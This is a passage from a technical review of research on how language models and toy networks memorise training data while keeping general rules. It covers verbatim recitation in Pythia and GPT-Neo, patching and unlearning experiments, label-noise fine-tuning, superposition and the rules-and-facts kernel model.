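Language models trained on ordinary text can recite long passages from it word for word. They are a harder test for the four accounts than networks trained on wrong sums, because the recited text is usually fluent and correct, so memory and general rules often produce the same words. For example, when a model finishes the first sentence of a famous novel, its general knowledge of English could supply many of the words.

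The evidence is mixed on whether recitation can be separated from general language ability. Patching suggests that recitation relies heavily on that ability, much as small transformers reused parts of the rule to produce memorised answers. But researchers have reduced recitation by editing a few weights or bypassing late attention layers, with limited damage to other abilities. Fine-tuning on wrong labels more closely resembles the earlier experiments, but a recent study of it did not measure how many of those labels the models memorised.

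### Telling recitation from prediction

In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) trained pairs of nearly identical models to find out what a model would do if it had never been trained on a given passage. They took a checkpoint of Pythia, a family of open language models, and continued training it in two separate runs. The control run used the original data, and the other used the same data with small parts replaced by new passages, repeated at regular intervals. The 100 passages, each 256 tokens long, came from web pages published after the cutoff date of Pythia's training data. The researchers also made a copy of each passage with its tokens in random order.

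The control model correctly predicted about 25% of the tokens that the other model had memorised, so prediction alone accounts for about a quarter of the recited text. Later checkpoints memorised longer stretches than earlier ones. All but one of the checkpoints also memorised more of the original passages than of the shuffled ones. Word order should make little difference if a model stores each passage as an arbitrary string.

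A language model can sometimes recite a passage without having memorised that particular passage. The Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights could recite some texts that seemed to occur only once or twice in its training data. When Huang, Yang and Potts inspected such rare texts, 54% followed templates, such as standard blocks of code, and 21% were variants of other texts. The rest continued an obvious pattern or combined common phrases. A checkpoint from before such a text appeared in training could already produce it or something close to it. When the researchers showed the same model a new passage once, in a batch of 128, it could recite at most about 12 tokens on average.

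### Patching the prompt

Huang, Yang and Potts tested which recited tokens depend on the prompt. They gave a model with 160 million weights the start of a memorised passage, followed by the text it had recited so far, and replaced the residual stream at one layer and one prompt position with activations from a random text.

Let $p_l$ be the share of such patches at location $l$ after which the model still produces the memorised token. The dependence of the $t$-th recited token on the prompt is then

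$$d_t = 1 - \min_l p_l$$

The paper prints a maximum, but its explanation makes sense only with a minimum. The score is 1 if patching some location always changes the token, and 0 if no patch ever does.

Tokens depended less on the prompt as the recitation went on. Many depended instead on nearby text through grammar, as a closing bracket depends on an opening one. Those that did depend on the prompt mostly relied on activations from the middle layers, which suggests that the cue is more abstract than the exact words. Huang, Yang and Potts conclude that no single activation in the prompt encodes the whole passage, and that the model may memorise some tokens and predict the others in the ordinary way.

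The first conclusion is better supported than the second. When the model predicts the thirtieth token, the 29 tokens it has already recited can act as a new cue. A model that had memorised every token, and recalled each one from the few before it, would also depend less and less on the original prompt. Patching one position at a time can miss a cue that appears twice in the prompt.

### Moving a memory into a model that lacks it

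The researchers could also run a better-controlled version of cross-checkpoint patching than Du and colleagues had, because the model receiving the activations had the same training as the other model except for the passages. Any difference between the two should therefore come from the passages.

Huang, Yang and Potts inserted activations from the model that had memorised a passage into the control model, using the same prompt for both. They left out tokens that the control model could already predict. Patching the last layer made the control model produce the next memorised token in 85% of cases, but no single-layer patch regularly made it recite four tokens in a row. The patches covered only the prompt, so the control model had to process each new token with its own weights.

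They then tested whether individual MLPs and attention layers had to change for the model to recite a passage. For an MLP, the measure is

$$R = \frac{p_{\text{in}} - p_{\text{none}}}{p_{\text{out}} - p_{\text{none}}}$$

Here $p_{\text{out}}$ is the success rate when the patch includes the MLP's output. The rate when it includes only the MLP's input, and the control model computes the output with its own weights, is $p_{\text{in}}$. The rate when it includes neither is $p_{\text{none}}$. If these rates were 60%, 40% and 10%, $R$ would be 30/50 = 0.6, so the control model's own MLP would achieve 60% of the effect.

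$R$ was above 0.5 for most MLPs and attention layers. It was about 0.3 for the MLPs in layers 1 and 3 and for attention in layers 1 and 4, which probably store more of the passage. Huang, Yang and Potts take the high values as evidence that recitation uses computations learned from general language modelling.

This test combines activations from one model with weights from another, as layer rewinding does. It shows that many layers can do much of their part in a recitation without having been trained on the passage, if they receive the right input. However, the two models share most of their training, so their weights should be very similar, and $R$ might be high for anything one of them had recently learned. Measuring $R$ for another newly learned skill would show whether recitation differs in this respect. General language ability is also a much vaguer thing to reuse than the bridge entity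 that Du and colleagues could erase in the two-hop task.

### Editing a small share of the weights

Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, found a more localised effect in GPT-Neo 125M, another small open model. They collected 442 training passages where the model, given 50 tokens, recited the next 50 exactly. Compared with other text, these passages produced relatively strong gradients in the lower layers. One attention head in layer 1 stood out and attended mainly to rare words. Recitation could also depend on a single word. In one passage, replacing "email", about 20 tokens before the end of the prompt, shortened the exact match by 45 tokens.

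Stoehr and colleagues then trained the model to stop reciting the passages by changing only the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients. This worked at least as well as changing all the weights and did less harm to the model's continuations of other text. Changing a random 0.1% of the weights did not work.

This shows that intervening on a few weights is effective, but not that those weights contain the passages. Stoehr and colleagues describe memorisation as spread over many layers, and their patching experiments identified different components than their gradients did.

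The model may also still be able to recite the passages after the edit. Huang, Yang and Potts applied three methods of removing memorised text to the same model. Two came from Stoehr and colleagues: gradient ascent, which trains the model to make a passage less likely, and the sparse version, which changes 0.1% of the weights. The third removes selected neurons. For each passage, they tried about 1,000 altered prompts, which either started or ended at a different point or had a word replaced by a similar one. The table gives the average number of tokens recited out of 50, using the altered prompt that recovered the most tokens for each passage.

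| Method | Original prompt | Shifted prompts | Similar words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 19 | 35 | 31 |
| Sparse fine-tuning | 23 | 36 | 34 |
| Neuron pruning | 4 | 14 | 11 |

With the first two methods, altered prompts raised the share of passages that the model recited in full from 22% to 56%. Pruning was more effective against altered prompts, but it often made the model repeat itself. The edits often blocked recall from one prompt without removing the passage from the model.

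### Neurons that shift a model between recall and reasoning

Tasks in which memory and rule give different answers provide stronger evidence for separability. *Neuron-Level Differentiation of Memorization and Generalization in Large Language Models* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) uses two such tasks. In the first, a model adds four numbers, but the training label is a made-up code instead of the sum whenever the third and fourth numbers form one of ten particular pairs. In the second, the model reads statements such as "Vicky is eagle", "Rose is eagle" and "Rose is crimson", and has to infer that Vicky is crimson. Training also links each name to particular colours, so the model may answer with one of those instead.

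They trained GPT-2 models from scratch and fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B with LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. They stopped training once a model sometimes recalled and sometimes reasoned. They then looked for pairs of nearly identical prompts that led to different behaviour, such as the same sum with its first two numbers swapped. For each neuron, which here means one coordinate of a layer's output, they averaged the difference in activation between the two behaviours. The differences were larger in later layers.

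To steer a model, Huang, Fu and colleagues shifted the neurons that best predicted its behaviour:

$$h_i' = h_i + \alpha\, s_i\, |\Delta_i|$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the average difference for neuron $i$, $s_i$ is +1 or −1 depending on the direction, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The last column of the table shows how often steering towards recall produced an answer that fitted neither behaviour.

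| Model and task | Recall changed to rule | Rule changed to recall | Neither, when steering to recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, statements | 83.7% | 35.8% | 30.4% |
| GPT-2, addition | 70.3% | 67.6% | 17.7% |
| Llama, statements | 65.9% | 50.9% | 29.8% |
| Llama, addition | 92.3% | 66.7% | 33.3% |

Steering towards the rule had milder side effects, with between 2% and 15% of answers fitting neither behaviour.

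The same neurons also steered a second Llama model, fine-tuned on the same task from a different random seed, in 55% to 77% of cases. They worked less well across tasks. Neurons found with addition changed recall to reasoning on the statements in 65.9% of cases, but changed reasoning to recall in only 22.8%. Neurons found with the statements hardly worked on addition, with success rates of 15.4% and 9.3%. They are therefore not general memorisation neurons.

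Random shifts to the same number of neurons never steered the model, and none of the resulting answers matched either behaviour. But these shifts were probably too large, because the experimenters drew each one from a range as wide as the largest shift in the real intervention. Random shifts of the same sizes as the real ones would be a fairer comparison.

These results are evidence against overwriting, since a modest change to the activations often brought back the rule's answer. They don't distinguish between switching and override, because the intervention acted on every layer and may have either uncovered an answer the model had already computed or made the model compute one. The models were also so finely balanced that swapping two numbers could change their behaviour, and a firmly memorised answer might be harder to shift. In the modular arithmetic network of Doshi and colleagues, removing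 one group of neurons left the other group's behaviour largely intact, which is stronger evidence of separate mechanisms.

### Bypassing attention in later layers

Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal (2025), in *Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution*, tried to separate recitation from other abilities in six GPT-Neo and Pythia models with 1.3 to 12 billion weights. They bypassed the attention in one layer by making every position attend only to itself, as Du and colleagues had done with individual heads. For each model family, they tested recitation on 15,000 memorised passages and general ability on five standard benchmarks.

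In the smaller GPT-Neo model, bypassing single layers in the last quarter of the network greatly reduced recitation, with little loss on the benchmarks. Bypassing early layers also stopped recitation, but the model could no longer write coherent text. Bypassing one late layer had less effect in larger models. When Menta and colleagues bypassed a whole quarter of the layers at once, exact recitation fell to nearly zero in every model, and bypassing the last quarter did the least harm to other abilities. Scores on language understanding fell more than scores on simple science questions and everyday physical reasoning.

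Part of the contrast between recitation and general ability comes from the way they were measured. An exact match in GPT-Neo requires 50 correct tokens in a row. If bypassing a layer reduced the chance of each correct token from near certainty to 95%, the share of passages recited in full would be

$$0.95^{50} \approx 0.08$$

Such a change might barely affect scores on a multiple-choice benchmark, so a mild disturbance of the whole model could look like a selective loss of memory. That is probably not the full explanation, because bypassing a late layer also did little harm to the model's token-by-token predictions on Wikipedia articles.

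Recitation seems to depend on both early and late layers, as memorised labels did in image classifiers, so the importance of late layers here is consistent with the strong gradients that Stoehr and colleagues found in early ones. The model's other abilities also depend on early attention, but they remain partly intact without late attention. Menta and colleagues did not intervene on the MLPs, so their results cannot show whether the MLPs store the passages.

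### Wrong labels in fine-tuning

Experimenters can fine-tune a pretrained model on labels they know are wrong. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) reports experiments with three models on 10,000 reviews labelled positive or negative. The experimenters flipped up to 40% of the labels, trained the models for three passes through the data and tested them on new, correctly labelled reviews.

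| Model | No labels flipped | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 91.3% | 90.7% | 88.8% | 75.5% |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 94.4% | 90.7% | 81.6% | 57.7% |
| Llama-2-7B | 94.1% | 91.6% | 95.1% | 85.1% |

Small differences in this table mean little. Three repeats of the Llama-2 run at 40% noise, each with a different random seed, gave accuracies of 95.7%, 83.5% and 27.2%. Accuracy also depended on which labels were flipped. The 75.5% for GPT-2 comes from flipping the labels of examples selected for their influence on training, while flipping random ones gave 82.3%. Wrong answers did more damage than spelling or grammar mistakes in the input, both here and in question answering and translation.

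The models' early layers generally stayed similar to those of a model trained on correct labels, while later layers changed much more. Attention patterns changed little. The main measure of similarity, linear CKA, equals 1 when two layers arrange the same inputs in the same way, ignoring rotation and overall scale. Models trained on correct labels from different random seeds scored at least 0.89 against each other, while models trained on noisy labels scored as low as 0.11 to 0.42. Layer representations also changed for reviews on which the model's answer stayed the same. In the last layer of Qwen2 at 40% noise, similarity was 0.61 for those reviews and 0.26 for reviews on which the answer changed.

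These changes don't show that the models lost the rule, even though they look like overwriting. CKA gives most weight to the directions in which activations vary most. After fine-tuning on correct labels, the direction of greatest variation in the late layers probably separates positive from negative reviews. A model fine-tuned on noisy labels that separates them less widely could have a low CKA score even if a probe could still tell them apart.

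The experiments also do not show how much the models memorised, because the experimenters tested them only on new reviews. A model may have learned a weaker rule without memorising many flipped labels. Dankers and Titov measured memorised labels and found that, in the language models they tested, memorisation depended more on the first half of the layers than on the second. The layers that change most under label noise may therefore not be the ones that store the exceptions.

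### A changed read-out without memorised examples

Laubrock studied how post-training, the further training that turns a language model into an assistant, changes how the model uses information to answer questions. The study showed that models with 4 to 12 billion weights can hold the information needed for a correct answer and still answer wrongly. This finding matters for the override account, although the study was not about memorisation.

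The clearest example is a set of true and false negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Probes separated the true statements from the false ones perfectly in the base models, which have had no post-training, but the answers of two of these models separated them poorly. Laubrock measured this with a sensitivity score that is 0 at chance, negative if a model tends to rank false statements as more likely to be true, and at most 4.54 on this dataset. OLMo 2 scored 0.80 and Apertus −0.88, which rose to 3.36 and 4.54 after the first stage of post-training. A probe trained on statements without "not" put the negated ones in the wrong order, so the base models may have judged only whether the city and country belonged together.

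To locate the change, Laubrock joined the lower layers of one checkpoint to the upper layers of the other. Both checkpoints came from the same pretrained model, so joining them required no trainable stitching layer. The improvement remained when the first 8 of the 32 layers came from the base model, but disappeared when the first 16 did. The change therefore depended on layers well below the output.

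The next patching experiment inserted the post-trained model's activations into the base model, either at the positions of the statement or at those after it. By the middle of the network, patching the positions after the statement produced most or all of the improvement, much as it had for judgements about who wrote a text. In earlier layers, the two models differed. Patching only the statement at layer 12 of OLMo 2 gave the base model 82% of the improvement, while in Apertus patching the statement never gave more than 23%. In OLMo 2, post-training had changed how the model represented the statement, and the base model's upper layers could already use the new representation. A gap between what a probe can read from the activations and what the model answers therefore does not prove that the fault lies only in the last layers.

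Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations and about 2,000 news texts labelled, either correctly or at random, as written by a person or an AI. Sensitivity on new news texts rose to 4.28 with correct labels but was 0.13 with random ones. In both cases, probes on the texts themselves worked almost as well as before, while the activations at the position of the answer changed considerably.

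Training on correct labels could also make the model's answers worse. After training on correctly labelled news, the model scored −0.58 on chat messages, although a probe still separated AI-written from human-written messages with a score of 1.32. The model based its answers on features that distinguish AI-written news from human-written news, but in the chats these features indicated the wrong label.

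Training can thus change a model's answers while much of the information needed for the correct answers stays readable inside it, as the override account requires. But here the change affects a whole type of question at once. To override the rule on a single memorised example, a network must also recognise that example and still apply the rule to similar inputs. Laubrock tested the models on new texts, so the results cannot show whether the models had learned to do this for any of the randomly labelled texts.

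## Two simplified models of when a network can hold rules and exceptions

Trained networks differ in size, data, loss and weight decay all at once, so experiments on them rarely show which of these lets a network keep a rule while memorising exceptions. Two models are simple enough to analyse fully or almost fully. The first is a tiny network that stores individual training examples when it has little data and general features when it has a lot. The second is a learner that, with enough spare capacity, can fit every random label and still learn the rule about as well as if it had ignored those labels.

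In the first model, memorised examples compete with features for the same two dimensions, while in the second, the network stores exceptions mostly in dimensions that have almost no effect on new inputs.

### Examples and features in superposition

Superposition means that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that the layer represents as a direction in its activations. Two dimensions have room for only two perpendicular directions, but a network can represent five features there by spacing their directions like the corners of a pentagon. When one feature is active, its neighbours then appear slightly active too, which causes few errors if features are rarely active together.

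In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) asked whether a network could also store memorised examples in superposition. Single examples should suit this kind of storage well, because the network never has to recall two at once.

Their inputs are lists of 10,000 numbers, one per feature. Each number is 0 with probability 0.999 and otherwise random, so an input has about ten active features. The researchers scaled every input to length 1. The network compresses the input $x$ into two numbers, $h$, and then tries to rebuild it:

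$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b)$$

The correct output here is always the input itself, so no label is wrong. But the network can't represent 10,000 numbers with two, so it has to lose most of the input.

After training on a small dataset, the weights for the individual features looked disordered, but the hidden activations of the $T$ training examples were evenly spaced around a circle, forming a regular polygon with $T$ corners.

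A little algebra shows how a polygon can work as a memory. Suppose no two training examples share an active feature, which is nearly true, since only about 1% of pairs do. When the network receives example $i$, the product $W^T h_i$ is a mixture of all the stored examples, with example $i$ weighted most heavily. The constants $b$ can subtract just enough to bring its two neighbours down to zero, and ReLU removes everything below that. Only example $i$ remains. It comes out at the right size if the radius $r$ of the circle satisfies

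$$r^2\left(1 - \cos\tfrac{2\pi}{T}\right) = 1$$

Five examples need a radius of 1.2 and thirty need 6.8. Fitting in more examples therefore requires larger weights, which weight decay penalises. In the experiments, the hidden activations had the largest norm at around 30 examples.

On large datasets, the picture reversed. Five features formed a pentagon, and the network largely ignored the other 9,995. Henighan and colleagues measured the change with the share of a dimension that each training example has to itself:

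$$D_i = \frac{\lVert h_i\rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat h_i \cdot h_j)^2}$$

where $\hat h_i$ is $h_i$ scaled to length 1. In a polygon of ten examples, each has $2/10 = 0.2$ of a dimension. The same measure applied to features is close to zero on small datasets and jumps for five of them on large ones. In between, neither examples nor features have much of a dimension to themselves.

### The peak in test error

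Error on new inputs was highest in this middle range, so adding data sometimes made the network worse. This is double descent again, but with the amount of data varying, and it happened without any label noise. For networks with four hidden dimensions, longer training raised the peak in error, and very strong weight decay removed it.

With two dimensions, the geometry is more informative than the test loss, which changes little. A network that output only zeros would have a test loss of exactly 1, because every input has length 1, and the reported peak is about 1.01. The general solution also improves the loss very little, since rebuilding five of 10,000 equally common features perfectly would lower it by about 0.0005.

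Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher, repeated the experiment in a comment published with the paper. He found the same three ranges, but at quite different places:

| | Henighan and colleagues | Jermyn |
|---|---|---|
| Middle range begins | About 700 examples | About 100 |
| General features appear | About 5,000 examples | About 20,000 |
| Highest test loss | About 1.01 | Up to 5,000 |

Neither side could explain the differences, though Henighan and colleagues suspected a mismatch in settings. In another comment, Marius Hobbhahn reports double descent with a tenth as many features, with other loss functions, and with a ReLU added between the layers. The pattern seems robust, but the dataset sizes at which it changes are not reliable.

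Jermyn also looked at what determines when general features appear. Changing how often features were active moved the transition, but changing the weight decay did not, just as it barely moved the critical dataset size in grokking. In the two-dimensional network, general features appeared once each feature had occurred about ten times in the training set, though this held less closely with more hidden dimensions.

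### One memory in place of one feature

The network can hold memories and features together if some training examples are repeated. Jermyn trained it on 30,000 examples, one of which appeared five times. It stored that example along with four general features, instead of the five features it would otherwise have stored. When more than five examples were repeated, it stored five of them and no features.

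Jermyn's rough explanation compares how much storing a repeated example and storing a feature would each lower the training loss. With 30,000 examples, a given feature is active about 30 times. An example has about ten active features, so one that appears five times accounts for 50 active values, and storing it lowers the loss more than storing a feature. If it appears only twice, it accounts for 20, and storing a feature lowers the loss more. Consistent with this, repeating examples two or three times made no difference. Over a range of larger datasets, the number of repeats needed to make a difference rose roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset, as expected from this argument.

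Memorisation replaces general structure here because the layer can store only about five items. The addition network of Du and colleagues had far more capacity, and because some of its training labels were wrong, storing exceptions as well as the rule reduced its training loss.

Chris Olah, who co-wrote the paper, tried a version of the measure on a network with 512 hidden neurons trained on MNIST. A few training images scored almost 100 times higher than typical ones, and they tended to be oddly drawn digits. The network may have memorised these images in directions of their own, but Olah calls the evidence far from conclusive. He did not test whether the network would misread those digits if it had not been trained on them.

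### The rules-and-facts model

The rules-and-facts model, proposed in 2026, mixes labels that follow a rule with labels that the learner can only memorise. Each input is a list of $d$ random numbers. The rule comes from a "teacher", a fixed list of $d$ weights hidden from the learner. The label is +1 if the weighted sum of the input is positive and −1 if it is negative. For a share $\varepsilon$ of the training examples, called facts, a coin flip decides the label instead. The model also has a parameter $\alpha$, the number of training examples divided by $d$.

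The learner's generalisation error is the share of new inputs on which it disagrees with the teacher. Its memorisation error is the share of coin-flip labels it gets wrong. Guessing gives 50% on both.

A linear learner, with one weight per input number, cannot do well on both the rule and the exceptions once it has more than a few examples per weight. If it copied the teacher exactly, it would get half of the coin-flip labels wrong, because they don't depend on the teacher. To fit them, it has to move its weights away from the teacher's.

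A network with a very wide hidden layer can escape this conflict, even if the hidden weights stay random and only the output weights are trained. At infinite width, such a network amounts to kernel regression, which scores an input by its similarity to each training example:

$$f(x) = \sum_i c_i\,K(\rho_i), \qquad \rho_i = \frac{x_i \cdot x}{d}$$

Training sets the coefficients $c_i$, and the kernel $K$ depends on the activation function. When $d$ is large, only two properties of the kernel affect the errors, so a simple formula can stand in for all of them:

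$$K(\rho) = \mu_1^2\,\rho + \mu_\star^2\,\rho^2$$

With $d = 10{,}000$, two unrelated inputs typically have a $\rho$ of about 0.01, while an input has a $\rho$ of 1 with itself. The first term is small for any one pair, but over thousands of examples it adds up to a weighted sum like the teacher's, so it can learn the rule. The second term is about 0.0001 for unrelated inputs. It matters only when the network receives a training example again. If $w$ stands for the weights that the first terms add up to, the scores are approximately

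$$f(x_{\text{new}}) \approx w \cdot x_{\text{new}}, \qquad f(x_i) \approx w \cdot x_i + \mu_\star^2\,c_i$$

Each training example therefore has its own term, which can correct the rule's answer without affecting new inputs. The modular arithmetic network of Doshi and colleagues likewise combined support for the rule's answer and the memorised answer in a single sum.

### Why the memory can cost nothing

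The learner minimises its training error plus a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on the size of its weights. For the square loss, the solution has a surprising property. The generalisation error depends on the kernel and the penalty only through

$$s = \frac{\lambda + \mu_\star^2}{\mu_1^2}$$

so the private terms protect the rule in the same way as the penalty does. Both stop the linear part from bending to fit the coin flips. The difference is that the penalty makes the learner forget some of them, whereas with private terms and a penalty close to zero it remembers them all.

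The best value of $s$ is

$$s_{\text{best}} = \frac{\pi}{2(1-\varepsilon)^2} - 1$$

It rises with the share of coin flips but does not depend on the amount of data. If $\mu_\star^2/\mu_1^2$ equals this value, the learner needs no penalty and reaches its lowest generalisation error while remembering every fact. If the ratio is lower, the learner needs some penalty to minimise its generalisation error, and therefore forgets some facts. If the ratio is higher, the linear part is too weak, and the learner learns the rule less well even without a penalty.

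Take $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 2.22$. With 1,000 numbers per input, that means about 2,222 training examples, 222 of them with coin-flip labels. Half of those agree with the teacher by chance, so about 5% of all labels are wrong, the same share as in the main addition experiment of Du and colleagues. The best $s$ is 0.94. The formulas then give these errors, where erf is a smooth S-shaped activation function:

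| Learner | New inputs wrong, best penalty | Facts wrong, best penalty | New inputs wrong, almost no penalty | Facts wrong, almost no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 20.8% | 24.4% | 22.9% | 19.6% |
| Wide, erf | 20.8% | 16.7% | 22.1% | 0% |
| Wide, ReLU | 20.8% | 1.3% | 21.2% | 0% |
| Ideal kernel | 20.8% | 0% | 20.8% | 0% |

All four learn the rule equally well with the best penalty but differ greatly in how many facts they memorise. The ReLU network can memorise every fact while losing 0.4 percentage points of accuracy on new inputs. The formulas are exact only as $d$ goes to infinity, but simulations with 3,000 numbers per input matched them closely.

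An error of 20.8% is high because two examples per weight is very little data. No learner could get below 20.1% with that amount. With 100 examples per weight, the error falls to about 3%, and the network still remembers every fact. From there, quadrupling the data halves the error, whereas the best possible learner would cut it to a quarter. Whether any network can match that while memorising the facts is an open question.

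Perfect memorisation requires a hidden layer that is wide enough relative to the input. Both errors fall as the layer widens, up to the infinite limit, which agrees with what Liu and Lu saw in wide networks under label noise. With the square loss, a kernel can reach its lowest generalisation error while memorising everything. The hinge loss stops penalising an answer once it is right by a clear margin. With this loss, a tuned ReLU network gets 20.3% of new inputs wrong at the same point, but no kernel can reach its lowest generalisation error while memorising everything.

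### Inputs that are not random

The private terms stay private because random inputs are almost unrelated to each other, but real exceptions often involve items that also appear in other examples. *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization* (2026) analyses such a case, also with kernel regression. The learner has to infer an order from pairs (if A comes before B and B before C, then A comes before C) and also memorise an exception to that order. It can do both, but adding the exception makes success depend on exactly how it represents the items. Language models fine-tuned on ordered relations followed the rule but also made the kinds of systematic mistakes the theory predicts.

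The rules-and-facts paper tested its theory on photographs. The rule was to tell cats from dogs, and the facts were 1,228 photographs of cars with random labels. Two kernels that the theory predicted would perform identically performed differently, so the theory's two numbers are not enough to describe a kernel on real images. With random hidden layers, the output weights that did best on new cats and dogs gave many of the cars the wrong label. With the hidden layers of a trained four-layer network, the output weights that did best on new cats and dogs also gave every car its assigned label.

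This suggests that training can produce the kind of representation that is ideal in the theory. But the task made this easier because every exception was a car, so a network could give cars their own features without disturbing those for cats and dogs. By contrast, a mislabelled sum in the addition task looks just like a correctly labelled one.

### Harmless memories and useful ones

The private terms are related to benign overfitting, a result from 2020. Peter Bartlett and colleagues proved that a linear model can fit noisy data exactly and still predict almost as well as possible. This requires inputs that vary strongly in a few directions and weakly in a great many others. The model can then spread the noise in small amounts over the weak directions, where it has little effect on predictions for new inputs. With $n$ examples, $k$ strong directions and effectively $R$ weak ones, the noise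 adds an error of the order of $k/n + n/R$ times its variance. For 1,000 examples, 10 strong directions and 100,000 weak ones, this sum is 0.02. Bartlett and colleagues treat the fitted noise as a harmless by-product, whereas in the rules-and-facts model remembering it is part of the task.

Vitaly Feldman argued, also in 2020, that memorisation can be necessary for the best accuracy on new inputs. Many datasets have a long tail of rare types, such as unusual breeds or odd handwriting, and a training set may contain only one example of each. A learner cannot distinguish an error from the only example of a type that will appear again. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 training examples are the only one of their type, and each type makes up one in 10,000 new inputs. A learner that does not fit these examples could get up to 20% of new inputs wrong. This argument applies to rare examples with correct labels,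 but not to the random labels in the rules-and-facts model, because memorising those never helps with a new input.

### What is missing compared with a transformer

These models cannot show which of the four accounts holds inside a trained transformer. They have no intermediate steps, like the bridge entity in a two-hop question, that memorisation could reuse. They also have no sequence of hidden layers in which a later answer could replace an early one. The rules-and-facts model simply adds the rule's score and the private term. Its theory describes only the finished solution, so it cannot explain why Du and colleagues' network gave true sums before wrong ones.

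If large models store memories in superposition, as the network of Henighan and colleagues does, patching experiments will not find a single neuron that holds a particular memory, and experimenters will have to look for directions instead. Both hidden neurons in that network take part in every stored example, so ablating either one would damage all the memories at once. The toy network cannot show whether large models store memories this way.

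One theoretical result does concern transformers. Saravanan, in *Bayes-Optimal Coexistence via Fact Localizability in Trainable-Feature Decoder-Only Transformers*, constructs a small one whose activations have two separate parts. One part carries the rule, and MLP neurons that respond only to a narrow range of values in the other part store the facts. For $m$ facts and a second part with $d_\perp$ dimensions, the extra error on the rule is at most

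$$\delta^2\left[m\,e^{-25d_\perp/128} + m(m-1)\,e^{-75d_\perp/224}\right]$$

where $\delta$ is the size of the largest correction that a fact requires. For 1,000 facts, the bracket is about 0.11 with 50 dimensions and about 0.000003 with 100, so a modest amount of spare room is enough. Setting a fact's output weights to zero deletes it and leaves the rule unchanged.

The proof shows that such weights exist, but not that training would produce them. Pretrained language models do not seem to be organised so neatly, since Huang, Yang and Potts could often recover a supposedly deleted passage by changing the prompt.
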